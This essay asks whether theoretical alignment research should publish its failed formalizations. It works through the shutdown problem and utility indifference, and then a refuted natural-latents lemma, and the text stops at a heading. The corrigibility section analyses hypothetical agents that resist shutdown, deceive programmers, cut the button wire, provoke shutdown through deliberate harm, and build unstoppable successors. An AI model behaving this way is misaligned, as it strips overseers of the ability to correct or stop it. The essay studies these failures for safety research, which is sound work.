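# Should theoretical alignment research publish its dead ends and failed formalizations?

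## What a dead end is in theoretical alignment research

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Much of it consists of experiments on existing models, but theoretical alignment research relies mainly on definitions, proofs and conceptual argument. Its best-known branch is agent foundations, the search for a mathematical account of agency: what it means for a system to have a goal, reason under uncertainty, modify itself or form abstractions. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth asks, for example, what it means for a chunk of the world to do optimization and how an agent can model a world bigger than itself.

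Researchers hope the answers will eventually help engineers design AI systems that stay safe even when they inspect and change themselves. Alex Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* compares the goal to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple formal machine captures everything a step-by-step procedure can compute. Agent foundations has no equivalent yet. Most attempts to develop one fail, or their authors abandon them, which raises the questions of whether to publish those failures and who should pay for it.

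### From an idea to a definition

A formalization is a mathematical definition meant to capture an informal idea. One such idea is optimization, which in this field roughly means steering the world towards some outcome. A powerful AI would be a strong optimizer, so it would be useful to check whether software is an optimizer before running it. That check requires a definition of optimization.

Daniel Filan, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, describes a natural proposal that a system S optimizes for a goal G if and only if G has a higher value than it would if S did not exist or had its parts randomly scrambled. This seems right for a chess program, because its side would win less often without it.

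The definition also counts a bottle cap as an optimizer, because the water stays in the bottle with the cap on and spills or evaporates without it. Yet the cap is only a rigid object that someone designed for a purpose. Excluding anything with a simple physical description would rule out the cap, but not Filan's second example, his own liver. A liver is complicated, and Filan would earn nothing without it, but nobody thinks it is optimizing his bank balance.

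Those cases show that the definition is too broad, and the later post shows that it is also too narrow. Suppose a decent Go player is trying hard to win a game, and the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing unseen behind the player, ready to take over if the player vanishes or starts making terrible moves. Removing the player would make that side more likely to win, so the definition absurdly implies that the player is not optimizing for a win.

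Other researchers have used the bottle cap example. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) cites it to support a different idea, that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs internally, not on the effects of its behaviour. *The ground of optimization* instead defines an optimizing system as a closed physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even when disturbed. It checks this definition against Filan's difficult cases. Altair's agenda includes the bottle cap in a list of nine test examples for any new theory, along with a ball rolling down a hill and a gas at thermal equilibrium. The agenda still treats the definition of optimization as an open problem.

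### Why failure is so common

Mathematicians usually start from settled definitions and ask what follows from them, but in agent foundations the definitions themselves are in doubt. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of work explication, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes as replacing an unclear and inexact concept with a clearer and more exact one. Mathematics can show that the replacement is consistent but not that it is good, because the original concept was never precise enough to compare it with. *Our research agenda*, by the agent foundations group Dovetail, acknowledges that the group's problems lack well-defined success criteria. Part of the task is to find definitions that people will agree on.

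Checking a proof more carefully does not reveal that it proves the wrong statement. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines an AI tool that proves inequalities on request and returns a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician had in mind. A computer can verify every line of that proof without detecting the mistake.

Levine's survey also has a good example of a definition that is perfectly consistent and still wrong. One tradition, from theoretical neuroscience, models an agent as a predictor that tries to keep its surprise low, where the surprise of an observation x is −log p(x), with p(x) the probability that the agent gave it beforehand. If the agent also chose its actions to minimize the surprise it expects, it would head for a dark, quiet room and stay there. The standard repair adds a goal distribution g, which records what the agent would like to observe,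 and scores a plan π by

F(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ),

where a lower score is better. The first term measures surprise against the agent's wishes in place of its predictions. The second, the mutual information between the hidden state of the world z and the observation x, rewards plans from which the agent expects to learn something. If an animal's g is concentrated on being at 37°C, for instance, a chill counts as a surprise, and the animal acts to warm itself up. Economics has a rival account, in which an agent maximizes expected utility, and Levine presents the two side by side, with a precise definition of goals and beliefs still to come.

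The standard models also assume that the agent is outside its environment and can model all of it, which is not true of any real machine. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant survey the problems that arise without that assumption. The agent's models have to fit inside the world they describe, and the agent has to reason about itself as another physical object, made of parts that can change or work against each other.

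Theoretical alignment research also lacks experiments. Altair (2025) says in *Agent foundations* that it is hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant, since the powerful agents in question do not exist yet. One commenter objects that without experiments nobody can tell a theory of agents from a tidy set of symbols that describes nothing, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out useful and forget the rest. Another answers that most experiments fail too, and that Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments came from this sort of theoretical thinking. Neither disputes that most attempts come to nothing. The first commenter's objection identifies a real difficulty, because a formalization can be wrong for years before anyone thinks of a counterexample like the bottle cap, whereas a failed experiment is usually easy to recognize.

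### Four kinds of dead end

A dead end is a proof attempt, definition or research programme that researchers have stopped pursuing because it failed or stalled. The four kinds described below differ greatly in what readers can take from them. The examples are invented.

The simplest dead end is a claim that a counterexample refutes. Suppose a researcher conjectures that two agents with the same goal never work against each other, and a colleague describes two that share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, so each keeps undoing the other's work. A reader can check this counterexample in minutes, learn that the claim is false, and try the same case on similar claims.

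A definition can also fail to capture the concept it was meant to formalize. Suppose somebody defines an honest AI as one that never outputs a false sentence, and then notices that a system can meet this definition while misleading people with carefully chosen truths. Every theorem about the definition still holds, but the reader learns a new desideratum, a property that the next definition of honesty must have.

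A proof attempt can stall without anyone refuting the statement. Suppose a researcher spends eight months trying to prove that a learning rule always settles on a single goal, proves it for two possible goals, and can neither extend the argument nor find a case where the rule fails. Readers of a write-up could learn which methods the researcher tried and where each one broke down, but not whether the general statement is true.

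A stalled proof is the hardest kind of dead end to write up. The author has no result to report and cannot say how much of the trouble lay in the problem and how much in their own skill. An honest account has to include dull routes as well as clever ones, and readers cannot verify that any of them is closed. A proper negative result, by contrast, can rule out a route in one sentence. Levine reports, for example, that without further assumptions nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits many pairings of the two. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) identifies a similar category in experimental science, where a null result may reflect a real absence of effect or just poor execution, and distinguishes it from both flawed methods and sound negative findings.

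Finally, people drop whole programmes. Suppose three researchers set out to describe AI goals with the mathematics of thermodynamics, publish two papers of definitions, and move on to other jobs before proving anything that others use. It would be useful to know why they stopped, but the papers look the same whether the mathematics failed, the money ran out, or the researchers found something more interesting. Altair, who is unusually frank about this, has no external commitments and stops work after deciding that it is no longer valuable. Altair hesitated to post an agenda at all because readers might take it as a promise to continue.

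### Forms of disclosure

Publishing, in the broad sense, means putting something into a lasting public record, and a journal article is just the slowest way to do it. The times below are rough order-of-magnitude guesses.

| Form | Cost to the author | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Private note | Minutes, with no background to explain | Outsiders cannot read it at all; insiders have to know whom to ask |
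| Comment or short post | An hour or so | Minutes to read, but hard to find again later |
| Forum post | Days, mostly spent explaining the problem to newcomers | Up to an hour, with no guarantee that an expert has checked it |
| Preprint | Weeks, for full definitions, proofs and related work | Hours, and readers must judge correctness themselves |
| Journal article | Months, including replies to referees | Hours, though referees have already filtered it |

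Low-effort forms of publication can be more useful than the table suggests. Filan's Go example, a few paragraphs written on the day the idea came, drew a serious objection. A commenter argued that if the player's real goal was for that side to win, then failing to hand the game to Shin was a shortcoming in the player's optimization, and perhaps the definition was not so wrong. A private note would not have been tested this way, and nobody surveying the field would have seen it. In its December 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research tries to track "things which didn't pan out", but it uses only public information, which excludes privately circulated Google documents.

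The Alignment Journal invites formalization attempts "that failed for an articulable reason". Publishing there is one of the more laborious options because the journal normally requires a public preprint as well.

### The file drawer, with and without data

The worry about unpublished failure comes from the experimental sciences. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named it in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979). Suppose a hundred laboratories test a drug that does nothing. At the usual threshold for significance, about five will find an effect by chance. In the extreme version of the problem, journals publish only those five studies, the other 95 stay in file drawers, and readers conclude that the drug works. Rosenthal could not see the unpublished studies, but he offered a way to calculate how many null results it would take to undermine a published conclusion.

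The real figures are less extreme but still bad. Lee cites Franco and colleagues, who found that about two-thirds of the null results from a set of publicly funded experiments were never written up. Lee also cites Scheel and colleagues, who compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 written under a scheme that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. They found positive results in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the guaranteed ones.

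Leaving a failed proof attempt unpublished does a different kind of damage. Other researchers can't see which routes people tried or how far each one went, so the next person starts with the same obvious lemma and gets stuck in the same place. The missing attempts don't bias any estimate, because a theorem that one person proves is just as true if ninety-five others tried and failed.

Definitions fall somewhere in between. If forty people each test a candidate definition against the same nine examples, and only the person whose candidate passes publishes, then passing is weaker evidence than it looks, for much the same reason as with the drug. Students and funders face a related problem when they judge the field's progress by the definitions that haven't been refuted.

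### The case for publishing and the case against

The strongest reason to publish dead ends is to save others from repeating them. In *Scientific Utopia* (2012), Brian Nosek and Yoav Bar-Anan describe colleagues who discover informally that they have all tried the same obvious approach without success. It is unclear how far this applies to agent foundations. Each duplicated year is a larger share of a small field's total work, but researchers in a small field can also ask each other what they have tried.

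Lee makes a newer argument that leaving failures unpublished made sense when finding the record of a failure took more work than repeating it, but language models now make such records easy to search. Lee presents this as an argument without experimental proof and draws the evidence from fields such as chemistry, where a failed reaction is a clear data point. The argument should also apply to stalled proofs, if somebody has written them down. A better record would also help outsiders judge whether theoretical alignment research is making progress, which they now mostly have to take on trust.

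The first argument against publishing dead ends is the time it takes. Altair admits to never publishing as much as intended, and an afternoon spent writing up a failed idea can't be spent on the next one. Publishing also takes readers' time, and even an honest report is noise if it takes more of their time than it saves. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) favours publishing more negative results in statistics, but calls publishing all of them impossible and uninteresting because trial and error is an essential part of research. Lee warns that a flood of low-effort failure reports could be worse than no reports at all.

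How much publishing a failed attempt discourages other researchers is harder to measure. Readers easily misremember "we could not prove this" as "this cannot be proved", which may put off someone who had the missing lemma. Publishing may also do harm if a failed route to safe AI contains ideas that help somebody build more powerful AI.

These objections are weak against publishing a counterexample, which fits in a paragraph and which any reader can check. They are much stronger against publishing the record of a stalled proof, which takes the longest to write and is the easiest to mistake for a refutation. But stalled proofs also seem the most likely to be duplicated, because without a record the next researcher can't know that someone has already tried.

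## A definition published together with its failure: utility indifference

An AI agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't pursue its goal once it is off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for a goal that would remove this reason. They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they studied a shutdown button as a small case. Their short workshop paper proposes a definition of such a goal, proves that it has some of the properties they wanted, and explains why it lacks the others. Other researchers still work from that explanation.

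### The button and the five desiderata

In the model, the agent first takes an action a₁. The programmers then either press the button or don't, and the agent learns which from an observation o. Press is the set of observations that mean the button was pressed. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂. It chooses both actions to maximize the expected value of a utility function U(a₁, o, a₂), which assigns a number to each possible sequence of events.

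The programmers start with two utility functions. Uₙ describes the normal task and may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button at all. Uₛ rewards shutting down safely. The problem is to combine them into a single U that meets five desiderata:

1. If the programmers press the button, U gives the agent a reason to shut down.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent them from pressing.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to make somebody else press it.
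4. The agent builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent pursues Uₙ.

Two obvious ideas fail early. One is to add penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. But the agent still gains by misleading people, so it has a reason to search for kinds of deception the penalty doesn't cover. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. Suppose its goal is to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to require. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

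The simplest combination uses Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 1, and the chance of a press is one half. An agent that doesn't try to influence the press then averages 5.5. If deceiving the programmers reduces the value of normal operation to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, the average rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, so the agent deceives them. If shutdown is worth 100 instead, the agent gains by provoking a press. Soares and colleagues prove a theorem for each direction and point out that the second could be very dangerous, since an agent that can't reach its own button might do deliberate harm to get the programmers to press it.

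Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10 would work only until the agent's circumstances changed. An agent that won the lottery, for example, would have more to lose from shutdown.

### The correction term

Armstrong had already proposed a way to keep the two sides equal. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI sitting on explosives while a human holds the detonator. The AI would normally try to get control of the detonator, but an AI that didn't care whether the explosives went off would have no reason to bother. So let some chance event X decide whether they go off, and compare the worlds E₁, where X happens, with the worlds E₀, which have the same history but where X doesn't happen. In every world ω in E₁, replace the original utility u(ω) with

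v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀),

where U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of the two groups. Subtracting one average and adding the other makes the groups equally good on average, and nobody has to understand u to do it.

Soares and colleagues adapt this to the button:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₙ(a₁, o, a₂) if o is not in Press,

U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₛ(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if o is in Press,

with the correction f(a₁) = vₙ(a₁) − vₛ(a₁). Here vₙ(a₁) is the normal utility the agent expects after action a₁, given that nobody presses the button, and vₛ(a₁) is the shutdown utility it expects after a₁, given that somebody does. The first term pays the agent for what it loses in a shutdown, and the second takes away whatever it would gain from one.

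With the numbers above, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9. Shutdown is now worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as normal operation, so the agent won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when the programmers press, as desideratum 1 requires, because f depends only on the first action and so can't influence the choice of the second.

But if p is the chance of a press after a₁, the expected value of a₁ is

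(1 − p) × vₙ + p × (vₛ + vₙ − vₛ) = vₙ.

Everything about shutdown cancels out, so until the agent sees a press, it behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody will ever press the button. This cancellation satisfies desideratum 5 but also causes both main failures.

### The cut wire and the coin

Suppose a wire runs from the button to the agent's machinery, and the agent could gain 0.01 utility from its normal work by using the wire's copper. If the agent cuts the wire, it will still see a press, but the machinery will keep running, so Uₛ will be −50 instead of 1. Any sensible agent should leave the wire alone.

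The corrected agent cuts it. Normal operation is then worth 10.01. The correction grows to 10.01 − (−50) = 60.01, so a press is also worth −50 + 60.01 = 10.01. Since 10.01 is more than 10, the agent takes the copper. Making the −50 a thousand times worse would not change this choice, because the correction would grow by the same amount.

In the original example, an agent writes the software for a construction project's heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt when somebody presses the button, but it won't if doing so takes any extra time or computing power. The same applies when it starts new processes or rewrites its own code. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent prefers any action with a higher vₙ, however small the gain and however large the loss in vₛ, which violates desideratum 4. They add that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes agents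 act on false beliefs, and so take bad gambles.

In the other failure, normal operation is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then "nobody pressed the button" implies heads, so vₙ is 10, and the correction makes the tails branch worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if promising to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news.

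This breaks desideratum 3. The agent would also dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads, which breaks desideratum 2. An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that the programmers shut it down in exactly those cases.

Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable by having the agent consider what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of treating the absence of a press as evidence about the coin. They were more pessimistic about the successors, where desiderata 4 and 5 seem to conflict. An agent that makes any effort to keep its machines stoppable is no longer purely maximizing Uₙ, and nobody had said how much effort it should make. They also admitted that they had simply assumed that Uₛ existed. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, for example, it isn't obvious whether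 shutting down means stopping the cranes, finishing the floor or taking everything apart.

### Attempts to repair indifference

Later work kept the correction term and much of its trouble. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use almost the same formula to move an agent from one reward to another, and concede that it isn't stable, because an agent that deleted its own correction would lose nothing. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the second reward. In the wire example, subtracting only 90% of vₛ makes a press worth 10.1 with the wire intact and 5.01 with it cut, so the agent leaves the wire alone unless it thinks the chance of a press is below about 0.2%. This does better on desideratum 4 but gives up some of desideratum 3, because a press is now worth 0.1 more than normal operation and the agent has a small reason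 to cause one.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) reports a similar trade-off in a simulation. The simulated agent runs a car factory. It gains 2 units of utility for each petrol car it builds until the public presses a "stop petrol cars" button, and loses 2 for each one after that. It can divert some production into lobbying for an earlier or later press. With Holtman's correction at nine-tenths strength, the agent built only assistants that it could stop, but it also lobbied a little.

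Holtman starts from the five desiderata and claims to meet them all. He attributes part of the 2015 failure to its model, which puts the utility function outside the simulated world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the function inside the world, where the agent can rewrite it. The agent then usually protects the function, including the part that governs shutdown, because a successor with a different function would score worse by the current one.

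That deals with self-modification but not with assistants the agent might build. The repaired agent was still indifferent to building an assistant with no stop function until Holtman added a large penalty for situations where a shutdown would go badly. Even then, the formula doesn't prevent it from building an unstoppable assistant that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown function counts only finished cars. Here Holtman relies on the expectation that advanced agents will want to keep control of their assistants anyway.

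The wire problem also occurs in the simulation, where the agent will either disable the button or press it if disabling it raises production by 1% for a single time step. Holtman recommends building the button so that interfering with it always leaves the agent worse off. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the proofs cover desiderata 1 and 5 much better than the other three. Carey had already described nearly the same example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), for an AI that learns what a human wants. That AI might find a slightly better use for the button's parts, and it fails to ensure that its subagents can be stopped.

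Holtman also found a new failure by asking whether an agent could violate one of the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the world reacts identically whichever reward function the agent contains. An agent could make this false by building a device that sabotages production only when it detects that the agent contains the shutdown function. The device never fires in reality, but it lowers the value that the correction subtracts and so raises the agent's score. *Utility indifference*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, warns more generally against ever putting a negative sign in front of a utility function.

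Most of the Arbital article catalogues attempted repairs and their problems, and the coin example reappears there in other forms. In one proposal, the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25%, whatever it does. Suppose an asteroid is 99% likely to hit Earth. The agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes, and then acts as if this had cut the chance of a strike to 25%. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed using the true chance of a press instead, and looking for an action that remains best once the agent accounts for its effect on that chance. In the asteroid case there may be no such action, because each choice changes the probability that justified it. They then tried cutting the causal link between the asteroid and the button inside the agent's calculation. The article leaves that version unresolved and raises the suspicion that the agent might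 end up assigning almost no probability to the real world.

### Giving up complete preferences

Soares and colleagues had suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization. The philosopher Elliott Thornley took this route. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he first explains why the problem is hard, proving three theorems that cover a wider class of agents than the 2015 results. Roughly, they show that an agent that prefers one state of the button will try to bring it about, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference, and that a more patient agent will sacrifice more now to control the button later. Any agent that reliably leaves the button alone must therefore violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, which gives researchers a list of places to look for a solution.

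*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops the condition that preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between two options, the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it, which is why a lottery win upsets an agent's finely balanced indifference to its shutdown button being pressed. With incomplete preferences, a lack of preference can survive such an improvement. Somebody may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, despite preferring mint with chips to plain mint. The paper proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length, so that no prize could make them prefer a longer life to a shorter one.

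In one of the paper's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow a likely shutdown or spend one paperclip on resisting it. Resisting gives 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing gives 1.2, so an ordinary maximizer resists. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing gives 1 paperclip rather than 0 if its life is short, and 3 rather than 2 if it is long, so it allows the shutdown.

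This answers the failure in which an agent gives something up to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, but an agent that gained 0.01 at every length of life by cutting the wire would still cut it. Thornley discusses a close relative of this case, in which the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the shutdown button, and replies that such resistance is accidental and that engineers can install several independent ways of shutting the agent down. Thornley also cites the 2015 worry about new agents that might resist shutdown, and replies that an agent can copy itself exactly with little effort, whereas making a capable agent without the safe preferences would probably take a whole training process, which people could watch for. That is a reasonable argument about effort, but it doesn't prove that the problem has gone away.

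Critics have focused on other points. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences will choose strategies that are worse in every respect than an available alternative. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems against this claim. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that Thornley's agents treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty, and may perform worse as a result. This resembles an old complaint that indifference makes agents act on false beliefs.

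### Changing the requirements

Some authors have accepted the recorded failures and changed the criteria for success. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson deliberately drop desideratum 3 and propose AI systems whose goal is to be shut down. Such a system would switch itself off if it escaped human control. They also address the 2015 objection that it might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, and argue that this danger is less serious than it looks.

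*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also removes the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. It avoids the successor failure by leaving the repair and preservation of safety measures outside its scope. *Corrigibility Transformation* reports its results against the original list, meeting desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5 directly and using an extension for desideratum 4.

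*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) turns the failure into an impossibility theorem: no single reward function can meet all five desiderata across a class of environments where the agent can, among other things, permanently overwrite its own rewards with a larger constant. Such a result can help show that a research direction is finished. The theorem is compatible with Holtman's positive result, which assumes that the agent's best action never alters its reward function.

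### Why others could use this failure

Later authors could check their own proposals against the numbered desiderata, and the model is small enough to rebuild in another framework in a few lines. Soares and colleagues also gave a reason for each failure. If they had reported only that indifference doesn't work, Holtman couldn't have traced part of the trouble to the position of the utility function. Holtman also used the old failures to test software, by running the 2015 formula in the simulator and checking that it misbehaved as predicted.

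That test also exposed a problem that the 2015 paper had left out. When the simulated agent is certain that somebody is about to press the button, the formula still requires its expectation given that nobody does, which means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong had warned of this in 2010 and advised avoiding it by using a quantum measurement as the chance event. *Corrigibility* replaced the quantum measurement with a button and didn't repeat the warning. Holtman's reference list doesn't include the 2010 report, so this looks like an independent rediscovery, nine years later, of a failure that was already public. The 2010 report also says that great care is needed to keep a self-improving AI indifferent, but it has no worked example of what could go wrong. The 2015 paper turned that general caution into a theorem with a concrete example, which later authors could build on.

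This case is probably not typical. MIRI's announcement of the report, *New paper* (2014), names the institute's Friendly AI research team as co-authors, and the report came out before MIRI began keeping much of its work private. The report also introduced the idea of corrigibility, so anyone writing about shutdown had a reason to cite it even if they didn't need the failed formula. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests AI models by inserting shutdown requests into recorded tasks, still cites it as a source of the shutdown problem.

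Publishing was also unusually easy for these authors because they could present a failed definition as the start of a new field, which is far more comfortable than announcing the end of an old one. And they chose which failures to include, so nobody outside the group can tell how many other ways of combining Uₙ and Uₛ they tried but never wrote up.

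## A published proof refuted by its readers: natural latents

Soares and colleagues knew what was wrong with their definition when they published it, but John Wentworth and David Lorell believed the proof they published in August 2025. Two readers refuted it about eight weeks later. The theorem was still true, and Lorell posted a correct proof a year after the false one. Nearly all of this happened on a public forum, so we can trace what readers contributed and some of what people had kept to themselves.

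### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when two minds can translate each other's concepts. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models of the world make the same predictions but may use different hidden variables. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, Alice would like some guarantee that her concepts correspond to something in Bob's model.

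Suppose X and Y are two things that both agents can observe, and Λ is a hidden variable, which statisticians call a latent. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X and Y are independent once you know Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from X alone, and also from Y alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. You can estimate it from any small pocket of the gas, and once you know it, measuring the molecules in one pocket gives you no further information about those in a distant one. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant, because you can see it in almost any patch of the frame, but the patches also share other things, such as the lighting, so colour alone doesn't mediate between them.

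These conditions give Alice her guarantee, and in the exact case the proof is short. Suppose Alice's Λ is a natural latent and Bob uses some other variable M that mediates between X and Y. By redundancy, Λ equals a function f(X) and also a function g(Y). Given M, X and Y are independent, so f(X) and g(Y) are too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So once you know M, you know Λ. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob might use X itself or Y itself as his hidden variable, so Alice's concept must be a function of each.

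### Stochastic and deterministic latents

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent falls short of them. The mediation error is I(X;Y|Λ), the information that Y still gives about X when you already know Λ. Redundancy error has two measures, and the refutation of the proof depends on the difference between them.

The deterministic version uses H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after you observe X or Y. The stochastic version uses I(Λ;Y|X) and I(Λ;X|Y), which measure how much information about Λ one observation adds once you have the other. Λ can stay very uncertain after one observation even if the second would add little, so the stochastic version is easier to satisfy.

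Suppose a die with an unknown bias is rolled 1,000 times and the rolls are split into two batches of 500. The batches are independent given the bias, and each gives about the same estimate of it, so the bias is an approximate stochastic natural latent. But 500 rolls give almost no information about the bias's tenth decimal place, so H(Λ|X) is large and the bias is not a deterministic natural latent.

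The obvious remedy is to round the bias. Coarser rounding leaves less uncertainty, but the two batches then have something in common that the rounded number doesn't account for. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a good compromise always exists. They thought that if some latent has stochastic errors of at most ε, then another has deterministic errors of at most Cε, where the constant C is the same for every pair of variables.

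The conjecture is easy to prove when the errors are exactly zero. X and Y then fall into matching blocks, the block label is a deterministic natural latent, and anything else in Λ is noise that can be discarded. The approximate case matters because stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, while deterministic ones have the cleaner theory. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, which introduced the stricter version, proves that such a latent is approximately unique. If the conjecture held, researchers could search for stochastic latents and reason about deterministic ones.

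### The bounty and the first proof

On 21 April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof with a constant of about 2 or 3, and possibly part of the money for a counterexample. Some readers posted half-finished attempts under the offer. One reader got stuck on just two flips of a biased coin. The best deterministic latent was sometimes the coin's bias and sometimes an uninformative constant, and the reader couldn't find a construction that switched between them at the right point.

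Wentworth and Lorell spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. On 22 August they closed the bounty with *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"), which gave a constant of 9.

Wentworth and Lorell's proof relied on a lemma they had published separately in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). Resampling a latent means replacing its value with a new one, Λ′, drawn from its distribution given Y alone. With the die, this means drawing a bias at random according to how likely each one is given the second batch. Since Λ′ depends on X only through Y, the error I(Λ′;X|Y) is exactly zero. According to the lemma, if both of the original latent's redundancy errors are at most ε, then the other error after resampling, I(Λ′;Y|X), is at most 9ε. In the rest of the main proof, they improved the resampled latent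 as far as possible and then merged its values until a single observation determined it exactly.

### The faulty step

The proof of the lemma has three steps. The first shrinks all the errors by keeping Λ with some small probability z and otherwise replacing it with a blank, which multiplies every error by z. A bound that holds for tiny errors must therefore hold for all errors. The second step replaces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an awkward measure of error, with an ordinary squared distance, on the grounds that the two agree when errors are tiny. The last step is geometric. Three hops of length at most √ε cover a distance of at most 3√ε, and the square of that is 9ε.

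The mistake is in the replacement. The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q).

To approximate the logarithm, let r = (√Q − √P)/√P for a given outcome. Then

ln(Q/P) = 2 ln(1 + r) = 2(r − r²/2 + r³/3 − …).

If r is close to zero, the r³ term is negligible, and what remains adds up to a squared distance. But the shrinking step doesn't bring r any closer to zero. Suppose an outcome has probability p = 0.1 under one distribution and q = 0.4 under the other. After shrinking, these are 0.1z and 0.4z, so

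r = (√(0.4z) − √(0.1z))/√(0.1z) = 2 − 1 = 1.

The z cancels, so the terms in the bracket are 1, 1/2 and 1/3 however small z is. The third term therefore never becomes negligible compared with the second.

In this example, the squared distance gives an error of about 0.2z where the true divergence is about 0.16z, a discrepancy that would only change the constant. The discrepancy is more serious when P is much larger than Q. If P gives the outcome probability 0.4z and Q gives it less and less, the true divergence grows without limit while the squared distance never exceeds about 0.8z, so no constant can make up the difference.

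Jeremy Gillen reported the mistake in a comment under the lemma in mid-October 2025. Gillen and Alfred Harwood had been working through the proof as a project with Dovetail. The lemma's authors first replied that P multiplies the whole series and does go to zero, so the flaw might not be fatal. That doesn't justify the step, because P multiplies the r² and r³ terms alike, so they shrink together. After going through the code and the algebra, the authors accepted that the approximation was invalid.

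Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the lemma, in which resampling multiplied the error by more than 10. With Lorell's help they soon had families of examples in which that factor could be arbitrarily large, so replacing 9 with a bigger number wouldn't fix the lemma. The conjecture might still be true, since resampling was only one way to prove it.

### The counterexamples that the authors threw away

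Harwood and Gillen (2026) report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found the flaw through a numerical search, after going through the proof carefully and feeling confident of every step. They only wanted to lower the constant, and ran the search to see how low it could go. When the search turned up a violation of the lemma, one of them was convinced that it was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for the bug before considering that the lemma might be wrong. Finding the flaw took about 20 hours of work on the proof, and understanding and verifying what they had found took several more days.

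In the comments on the lemma, Wentworth and Lorell admitted that they had already found similar numerical counterexamples, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, but "thought it was just numerical error". This was a reasonable guess, because some of the later counterexamples use probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, so it rounds 1 − 10⁻⁹¹ to exactly 1. Gillen and Harwood settled the question with sympy, a program that can calculate to any chosen precision. Sympy turned out to have a precision bug too, and they later moved to Mathematica.

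The lemma's post did include numerical results, which suggested a true constant of about 8, just under the proven 9. The authors attributed some irregularities in the graph to an optimizer that occasionally failed. So readers saw only the searches that agreed with the lemma, not the ones that contradicted it.

These search results were data, and omitting them made a false claim look better supported than it was, much as in Rosenthal's file drawer problem. It would have taken a minute to add a sentence to the post saying that some searches had broken the bound and that the authors suspected rounding, and readers would then have known exactly where to look.

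### Repairs and partial results

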